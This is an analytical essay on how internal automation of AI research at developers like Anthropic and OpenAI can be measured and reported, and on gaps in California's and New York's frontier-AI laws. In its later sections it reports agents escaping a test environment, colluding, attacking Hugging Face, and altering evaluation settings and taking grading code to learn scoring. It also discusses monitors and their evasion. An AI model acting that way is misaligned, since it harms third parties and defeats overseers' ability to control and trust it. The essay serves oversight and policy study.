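Disclosure could also speed up the race between developers. If one of them reveals that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose sending such figures only to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements, and think the remaining risk is small compared with the benefit of oversight. Developers already boast about how much of their code AI writes, which presumably puts pressure on rivals too. But a sudden shift towards internal research is the change a warning system most needs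 to detect and also the one most likely to alarm competitors, so confidentiality matters more here than for, say, staff policies.

Industry totals hide differences between developers and protect confidentiality less than they seem to. Suppose three developers each use 10 units of computing on internal agents, and one of them triples its use. The total rises from 30 to 50, or 67%. An official who sees only the total can't tell whether one developer tripled its use or all three grew theirs by two thirds. Each developer can also subtract its own figure from the total to learn its two rivals' combined use. Totals make sense for the public, but officials who might have to act need the figure for each developer.

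Delaying publication doesn't protect against attackers if the safeguards stay the same. A description of how a company monitors its agents would help a thief or a disloyal employee get around the monitoring, and could help the agents do so too. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider, when deciding what to black out, that a misbehaving AI might read the report. They would put everything about employees in a separate confidential annex, for the same reason that companies rarely publish the results of their security tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, it is usually safe for a company to describe how it trains a model to behave well, but not to describe the particular detectors that catch violations.

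Secrets in confidential reports could still get out once a government office holds them. Kwon and Casper mention security breaches and transparency laws that might force publication. They point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies have dealt with similar problems, but a government would need secure facilities and staff with the expertise to understand the reports.

The cost of reporting is uncertain. Charnock and colleagues didn't analyse it, though they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to make an inventory of its internal models. Later reports could reuse test results and safety documents that the company produces anyway. Delaney and colleagues would match the depth of each report to the size of the change since the last one. Requiring a report every 90 days could still encourage the kind of rushed work that led Anthropic to space out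 its regular evaluations.

A company may look less closely at its own practices if it has to publish what it finds, and this worry has no complete answer. Confidential filing reduces the embarrassment, but Charnock and colleagues concede that it can't stop a regulator from disapproving. Filing a report also doesn't prove that its contents are true.

### A figure triggers nothing until someone fixes a level

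If every developer filed an honest and complete report each quarter, an official might learn that agents now do five hours of work for every hour a researcher works, up from two hours the year before. That finding would lead to action only if someone had already decided which ratio calls for action and what the action should be.

Bodkin and colleagues make this criticism of metrics for AI R&D automation in general. They found in October 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic has an AI R&D threshold, but it hasn't tied that threshold to a level of code per engineer, agent running time or any other figure it publishes.

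Setting a trigger level is hard partly because nobody knows how automation relates to danger. Under the simple formula from earlier, a trigger at 90% automation would go off before most of the acceleration had happened, and one at 99% might leave no time to respond.

The same threshold would also be strict for a developer that counts a task as automated when an agent does most of it, and lenient for one that counts it only when no person intervenes. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could also understate their automation for fear of government intervention. A company can freely publish a figure that has no consequences, and may even advertise it. But if reaching 90% triggers a pause, the employees who classify the work have a reason to keep the figure below that. Using reports as triggers could therefore make them less reliable.

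Researchers have doubts too. Field and colleagues asked participants about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when crossed. The participants were split on whether regulators should set them, but almost all favoured transparency measures. One researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues objected that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that worries people. This is evidence that people who know the field disagree, but it doesn't prove that red lines can't work. Only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited took part, and the interviews were in August and September 2025, before most of the growth in agents' work that has made the question urgent.

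The objection is strongest against thresholds that would stop a company's work. A threshold that only obliges a company to answer questions can be rough, because a false alarm leads to a few meetings. Kwon and Casper suggest procedures that escalate when a developer reports certain capabilities or levels of risk. A government could, for instance, require an explanation whenever the computing used by a company's internal agents doubles within a quarter. This would compare each company with its own previous report, so differences between companies' definitions would matter less.

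Some triggers don't need a numerical threshold. Kwon and Casper mention the use of a system for listed tasks, its connection to new high-stakes work, and patterns of worrying incidents. The list of AI permissions that Chan and colleagues propose would suit this approach well. A company either allows agents to start a large training run without human approval or it doesn't, and a government could decide in advance what the company must do before allowing it. However, written permissions may not match practice, since a manager who approves every request within seconds has in effect already given permission.

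Kwon and Casper also describe a mechanical alternative, a limit on the total computing a developer may use to run an internal system before safety requirements apply. This would be harder to game than a definition of "research" or "deployment", but it might not track risk. A million harmless meeting summaries could use up the allowance, while a few hours of agent work on the training software would use very little of it.

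### Limits on the pace of development

Other proposals would restrict development directly, without first working out how much automation is too much. Bodkin and colleagues cite two from 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed capability checkpoints. The forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues proposed capping the computing power that developers may use for research aimed at making models more capable, and requiring developers to wait before using a new model for AI R&D.

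Checkpoints depend on what models can do, so they have the same strengths and weaknesses as capability tests. They would miss a company that runs thousands of agents just below the capability threshold.

A cap on computing limits the pace of research regardless of how much of it agents do. Someone has to set the cap, and the company has to separate capabilities research from safety research, though a single experiment can serve both. To enforce the cap, officials would need something like the distribution of computing that Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

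A cap meant to slow research as a whole would also have to cover more than the newest model. OpenAI reports that after it restricted its Astra model in August, other models used about 85% of the computing freed from Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed. Going by its percentages, total computing in those workloads fell by only about 2%. The restriction still achieved its purpose of confining one model.

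A compulsory delay can be imposed without measuring automation, because the rule only has to set the delay's length. If a three-month delay had started when Anthropic's staff first had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model could not have begun research work until 24 May, nearly seven weeks after the company announced it. If a developer never announced a model, the delay would help outsiders only if the developer had to report when the delay started. The developer could also keep running as many copies of its older models as it liked during the delay.

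Bodkin and colleagues propose a different gate, which depends on whether people understand the research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible then have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Together they must thoroughly understand its design and behaviour and have a good grasp of its results, but they don't have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. If they fail, they stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it waits until they have fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything.

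This replaces the question of how much automation is too much with one that an examiner can answer case by case. It doesn't measure danger directly, since people can understand a dangerous experiment. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as a pass, and a strict standard might halt a lot of current work. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, has no idea what they have been doing.

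## How far internal use runs ahead of public use, and whether its effects stay inside

Compulsory reports would cost companies money and some of their secrecy would be lost, so the reports are justified only if agents inside a developer do things that public figures would show too late. Internal use can run ahead of public use in lead time (the interval between a model's first use inside its developer and its release), in the volume of work that agents do, and in their autonomy, meaning how much they do without a person directing them. Critics of adoption measures usually focus on lead time, arguing that developers use agents long before the public does. It helps to consider the three separately, because a developer could release every model on the day its staff got it and still use it a hundred times as heavily as its customers do, or trust it with work that no customer would.

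### Lead time

Claude Mythos Preview is still the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff had it for 42 days before the company announced it, and they used it in their work. In March, weeks before the announcement, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams on how much more they produced with the model than without any AI. The company also marks the weeks of "internal access" separately from the launch in its charts of code per engineer and of agents' success rates.

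The second case rests on Willison's (2026) suspicion that OpenAI's employees got access in late July to the model that the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's September account charts the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at the prices customers pay. That use stayed near zero through February, reached about $50 in April and $150 in June, leveled off, and then climbed steeply from late July to about $600 in late August. If the suspicion is right, the lead time was about six weeks at most, because Willison was writing on 6 September, after the release.

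Other explanations fit the jump. A more expensive model raises the dollar figure even if researchers do no more with it. OpenAI had also restricted much of its training after 20 July, and researchers reportedly found other uses for the computing this freed. From 7 August, Astra could run only in higher-security environments, which should have made everyday use harder just as spending was rising.

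Claude Code, a tool rather than a model, had a longer lead time. Anthropic's staff were using it from about November 2024, some three months before the company launched it as a research preview in February 2025. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged until that launch, and over 80% by May 2026. Nearly all of that growth came after outsiders could get the same tool, although Anthropic's staff sometimes had newer models to run it with. The staff then changed how they worked much more than most customers did, and release dates don't capture this difference.

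Outsiders also have to wait for facts about internal use, and they have waited longer for some of these facts than for the models. The table shows both kinds of delay.

| What happened inside | When | When outsiders could know | Interval | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff began using Claude Code | About November 2024 | February 2025, the research preview | About 3 months | Lead time |
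| Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April, the announcement | 6 weeks | Lead time, up to the announcement only |
| OpenAI's staff may have begun using GPT-6 Astra | Late July | By 6 September, the release | About 6 weeks at most | Lead time, if Willison is right |
| Anthropic polled staff on their output with Mythos Preview | March | June | About 3 months | Delay in disclosure |
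| OpenAI's agents began to run for more hours than its researchers worked | Between June and mid-August | 6 September | 3 to 14 weeks | Delay in disclosure |
| Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold | By 15 July | 5 November | At least 16 weeks | Delay in disclosure |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work | August | 17 September | 2 to 7 weeks | Delay in disclosure |

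Outsiders had an answer to the question before the 16-week delay ended, because Anthropic published its own risk report in August. In November, they learned that METR thought the answer might have been wrong.

Three lead times are a small sample, and they are biased downwards because outsiders can calculate a lead time only once the developer has released or announced the model. If staff began using a model in July and it is still secret in December, its lead time is already longer than any in the table, but it doesn't appear there. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the data METR reviewed at Anthropic between August and October included performance figures for unreleased models.

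### The volume of agents' work

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Researchers run several agents at once, and those agents can start others, so the figure doesn't mean any one agent did three days of research in a day. Before June the agents' total running time was still below the researchers' working time, so it roughly tripled, or more, relative to human labour in about two and a half months.

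Use varies widely among researchers. OpenAI says that the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of model time a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, almost 12 times as much. Over 250 working days, the median would come to about $150,000 a year at customers' prices. OpenAI pays only for the computing, which presumably costs a good deal less. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and says the figures cover most but not all of their agent use.

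Running time is an imperfect measure of work, because six hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours it spends fixing a training run. It is still closer to the amount of work than a count of users would be, and it can be compared with a public figure. Anthropic reported in its study of Claude Code sessions that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Five days at OpenAI's rate come to 124 agent-hours per researcher, about six times as many. The ratio is rough, since Anthropic's figure is for time spent using the tool and OpenAI's adds up agents running in parallel. The gap with the whole public would be much larger, because people who use Claude Code are already among the public's heavier users of agents.

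The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code made 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, when Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code. The first percentage counts commits, which can be one line or ten thousand, so the two aren't strictly comparable. These figures imply about 58 million public commits a week, while the article says GitHub was processing 275 million in all. If both totals describe the same period, almost four fifths of GitHub commits were out of public view, and that doesn't count work done outside GitHub.

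Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time equals about 720,000 agent-hours a day. Its economists reported that interactive agents, the kind a person talks to, worked six hours for each hour an employee worked. If all 30,000 were interactive, that would take 120,000 employee-hours a day, or 15,000 people working eight hours each. Unless Anthropic has that many people at work every day, a good part of its agents run without anyone talking to them.

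People can look at very little of this work, judging by the monitoring figures that Anthropic published in September. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that one system checks what agents are about to do and can stop them. In August, that system analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 actions, or close to 700 a day. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which roughly 50 go to a human reviewer.

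A blocked action may be a harmless mistake, and most of the transcripts that no person reads are probably dull. But if 30,000 agents ran all month, a billion decisions would mean one per agent about every 80 seconds, which is a believable rate for an agent that reads files and runs commands.

A single project can use as much agent time as weeks of everyday work. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they used 880,000 agent-hours. At 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per day, a hypothetical research organisation of 1,000 people would take about 35 working days to use as much. The run would not have changed public adoption figures for that week. It might not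 have changed a quarterly average of internal use either, if the company counted only the agents its researchers use for daily coding.

### How Anthropic built its automation index

Usage volume is a poor indicator of who is in charge of the work. In a 2025 survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn their way around the codebase. In both uses, Claude worked with code that others had written, and others would decide what to do with it. In September, the company tried to measure how much this had changed.

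Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry behind the exercise. AI may pass from collaborating with people to leading them, making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic published the figures days after its chief executive had called on developers to coordinate a slowdown, and it said it wanted to shrink the gap between what companies know and what the public knows. IT之家 gives the method:

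1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, messages on its chat system Slack and other documents from July 2026, and drew from them about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are the finest divisions.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate copy of Claude gave each kind an automation level, on a scale that Epoch AI devised.

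The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI does the task with no person involved. In between, AI first assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家 compares the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars.

In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

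Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% may come from where the lines on the scale fall. If many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement in the model could move a lot of them over it in a few months. But the earlier formula for speeding up part of a process gives a reason not to dismiss the rise. The speedup depends on the share of work that no longer waits for a person, and tasks join that share only by crossing such lines.

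The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose Claude leads nine kinds of task that take an hour a week each and people lead one that takes 40 hours. Claude then leads 90% of the kinds of task but only 18% of the hours. A sample from July would miss work that agents had already made unnecessary. Having Claude rate Claude's work could also bias the result, and the direction of the error isn't obvious. The model might overstate Claude's role, or it might call a task "collaborative" because the records contain many human messages that changed nothing.

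One advantage of the index over every adoption figure is that it would change if the staff gave agents more authority without running more of them.

### What the agents still leave to people

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a second estimate of how much the agents matter, from outside the company. It is based on 11 weeks of work with internal benchmark scores, data on computing and staffing, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

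METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup in October to AI, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Lorica adds that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

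Even if the 26% of work Claude leads took no time at all, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast by the earlier formula. To double the speed, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. So if METR's estimate is roughly right, much of the speedup has to come from work that people still lead with an agent's help. This calculation assumes that the index measures a share of time, which it may not, and that models improve faster by the same factor as research. But METR came to the same view from other evidence. It found that AI mainly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

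A trigger that requires AI to lead most of the research would not have gone off during a period in which progress may have doubled.

OpenAI's evidence on autonomy supports the same conclusion. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. An AI classifier that reviewed researchers' sessions found that agents' success rate rose between January and July at nearly every level of difficulty. Yet over the past six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine, and those probably needed more help.

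Smaller signs suggest that agents have replaced some of the help researchers used to give one another. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that gained the traffic. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power over that period, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

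Anthropic has tried to test how well models choose what to do next in research, the part of the work that people most often claim for themselves. From real research sessions between January and March 2026, it picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, better 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, better 64% of the time.

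Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments at which the person had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. A fair test would include the many moments at which the researcher was right and the model might have misdirected the session. The improvement from one model to the next is harder to explain by this selection, since every model faced the same 129 moments.

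### Why the productivity figures run high

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its engineers' daily code since 2024 "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, contains an argument for why the overstatement should be large. Suppose that before agents arrived, research was half coding and half other work, such as thinking and reading results, and that every project needs the two in fixed proportion. If coding then takes no time, each project takes half as long. Researchers finish twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code, which is the most they can produce however good the agents get.

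Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so the assumption of fixed proportions must be wrong there, and engineers must be using much more code for each piece of progress. These conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with the modelling. But Anthropic's account gives examples of the extra code. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so without Claude nobody would have done it. Such work has some value, but it isn't equivalent to four years of progress towards the next model.

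The March poll has a similar weakness. The median of the 130 respondents thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects that the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such effects. The March poll's decent sample addresses the first of these objections.

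Human review has become the slow step in software development at Anthropic, which now has Claude read every proposed change before an engineer merges it. The company calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. Roughly two thirds would still have got through, and agents now write most of the company's code while people read a shrinking share of it.

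### When the effects leave the building

An adoption measure matters more because what agents do inside a developer can have effects outside it before release, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

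The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of evaluations and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI's staff noticed within about a day. On 20 July the company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks, and some other work stayed paused for longer. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

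In early September, evidence emerged that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident that Fortune reports OpenAI had failed to disclose. This was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face's servers, but it may be more useful as evidence about disclosure. Hugging Face has lawyers and security staff, while volunteers who find strange edits on a wiki page may not know whom to ask.

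The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, not working for staff. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays counts the coding agents its researchers use, and presumably excludes agents under evaluation or in training. A law requiring companies to report only staff use of agents could therefore miss the kind of agent that caused the year's worst known incident. The definition of internal use would have to cover any setting in which a developer lets agents act, including its own tests.

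Internal agents can also change the outside world with the developer's approval. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with Mythos Preview, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used systems. Anthropic says the hard part of cyber defence has since shifted from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough. Hardly anyone outside the company and its partners could use the model at that point, but it affected the people who had to write the repairs even though they had not adopted it.

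Faster research reaches the public less visibly, through better products. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old pace, customers get that improvement with each new model, and benchmarks detect it. But outsiders can't tell from the products what caused it. A bigger training run and heavy use of agents in research could produce the same benchmark score, and a government that wanted to slow AI development would need to respond differently to each.

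### How much of "long before public adoption" holds up

The known lead times before the public learns that a model exists run from about six weeks to about three months. "Long" is too strong a word for that, so the available evidence supports the defenders of outside evidence on this point. Getting to use the model can take longer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected partners, so the announcement did not start public adoption.

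Internal use can also grow quickly during six weeks of access before launch. Between late July and late August, the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents rose about fourfold, and a developer whose staff took up a new model at that speed could have rearranged much of its research by launch day. Public adoption starts only at release, so a trigger that waits for heavy use among customers adds months to the six weeks. The half a year or more by which OpenAI's staff led its business customers is a better estimate of the gap in how people use agents than any release date.

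The lag between internal and public use can't be measured for autonomy. Nobody has built an index like Anthropic's for law firms or banks, and most of them have no equivalent of a training run to hand over to agents. One could perhaps estimate when customers will run as many agents as Anthropic's researchers do, but it makes little sense to ask when they will let agents lead a quarter of the work of building the next Claude.

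Lead times could also grow for reasons other than secrecy. The voluntary government review of up to 30 days can delay a release, and security restrictions like those on Astra may delay it further. These precautions protect the public from a model that isn't ready, but unless staff also stop using it, they lengthen the period in which only the developer uses it.

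## What the laws now in force let outsiders see

California's reporting law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the US federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments, and a 2025 bill would require evaluations. Whether these measures give outsiders an early warning depends mostly on a few definitions.

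### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties relevant here fall on large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law applies whether or not the model has any customers.

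But the duty that produces the most public information does depend on customers. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a model that only staff use never needs a report. Giving a model to an outside company mainly for testing doesn't count as deploying it either.

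Two other duties apply to internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover both the protection of unreleased models' weights and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

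The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely the company connects it to other systems or how far staff rely on its output. A company could decide that a month-long trial by 50 researchers isn't extensive and put off the review until the trial ends. The word occurs only in the clause about that review, though, so it doesn't limit the duties to manage risks from internal use and to report.

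Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The developer can choose another reasonable schedule without the office's approval, as long as it tells the office in writing.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

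Faster AI research is not on that list. A developer whose agents had doubled the pace of its research could write a truthful and complete summary without mentioning the speedup. The law also doesn't require a developer to report how many agents it runs, how much computing they use or what share of its code they write. One developer might include such facts to explain why it considers the risk of sabotage low, but another in the same position could leave them out. Researchers have proposed detailed reporting templates that would specify what to include, but the law doesn't adopt any of them.

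A developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic takes in revenue at a rate of $80 billion a year, enough to cover the maximum penalty for one violation in under seven minutes.

### What stays confidential

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the secure online portal through which developers file their summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. The Legislature reasoned that releasing such documents could threaten public safety.

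An earlier version of the bill would have required more public disclosure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

Even other officials may not see the summaries. The law expressly allows the attorney general or Cal OES to pass incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't list internal-use summaries. Although the omission may not forbid sharing them, an official who wanted to warn the federal government about a worrying summary would have no express permission to share it.

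From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Neither has to include anything from the internal-use summaries, so if developers handed most of their research to agents in a year without accidents, that year's reports could be nearly empty.

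A developer filing every three months from the date the law took effect would have submitted three summaries by early October 2026. Cal OES's page about the portal lists the kinds of report it accepts but doesn't describe what the first ones contained or how many arrived. The law sets no deadline for anyone to tell the public, so the office would have to volunteer the information.

Outsiders can check the public duties more easily. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. Whether or not the complaint is right, the group could make it because OpenAI's commitments were public and anyone could look for the documents. Nobody outside Cal OES could notice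 a missing or empty summary of internal use.

### Why the attack on Hugging Face didn't count

California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. An incident qualifies if one of these things happens:

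1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

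Under the first of these, stealing a copy of an unreleased model wouldn't count as a critical safety incident until someone was injured.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). For a test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block hacking. In California's view, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

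The definitions make that view understandable. Nobody has reported injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI hadn't designed the test to see whether agents would break out, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But the fourth kind also requires that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than used a gap it had left open, and that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether both are true, since it decides whether to file.

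Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI itself revealed the attack and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these events triggered SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

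That amendment would have covered Hugging Face, but probably not the five agents that changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's own research computers, because those computers didn't belong to a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. The amendment also wouldn't give the state any information about routine use.

California eventually obtained records by other means. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit that the state filed in November also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Officials can obtain far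 more with a subpoena than from a summary, but they need a reason to issue one, and OpenAI had supplied it by disclosing the attack.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025, and the governor signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk, deployment and critical safety incident as California's law, and both laws leave "extensively" undefined. The two laws differ on several points that affect what officials learn.

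| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration of large developers | None | At least every two years |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three-monthly, or another reasonable one the developer chooses | Three-monthly, or another reasonable one the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that it has occurred |
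| Passing summaries to other agencies | No express permission | Permitted |
| Yearly report | From 2027, on incidents | From 2028, on incidents and anything else the office considers relevant |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large developer must file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. This gives officials a better idea of whom to ask, but the statement need not name any models or show how many unreleased ones a developer has.

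New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. But the rule covers the same four kinds of incident as California's, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would presumably fall outside it too.

New York's bigger advantage is that the office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. Without new legislation, it could require developers to report how much computing their internal agents use, though a company might argue in court that this goes beyond the law's focus on catastrophic risk.

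The office will need staff to use these powers, and it got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers will share the office's running costs.

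New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Narayan proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would help states that have no such law. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Singer and colleagues also think California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which suggests they don't consider its present law sufficient for that.

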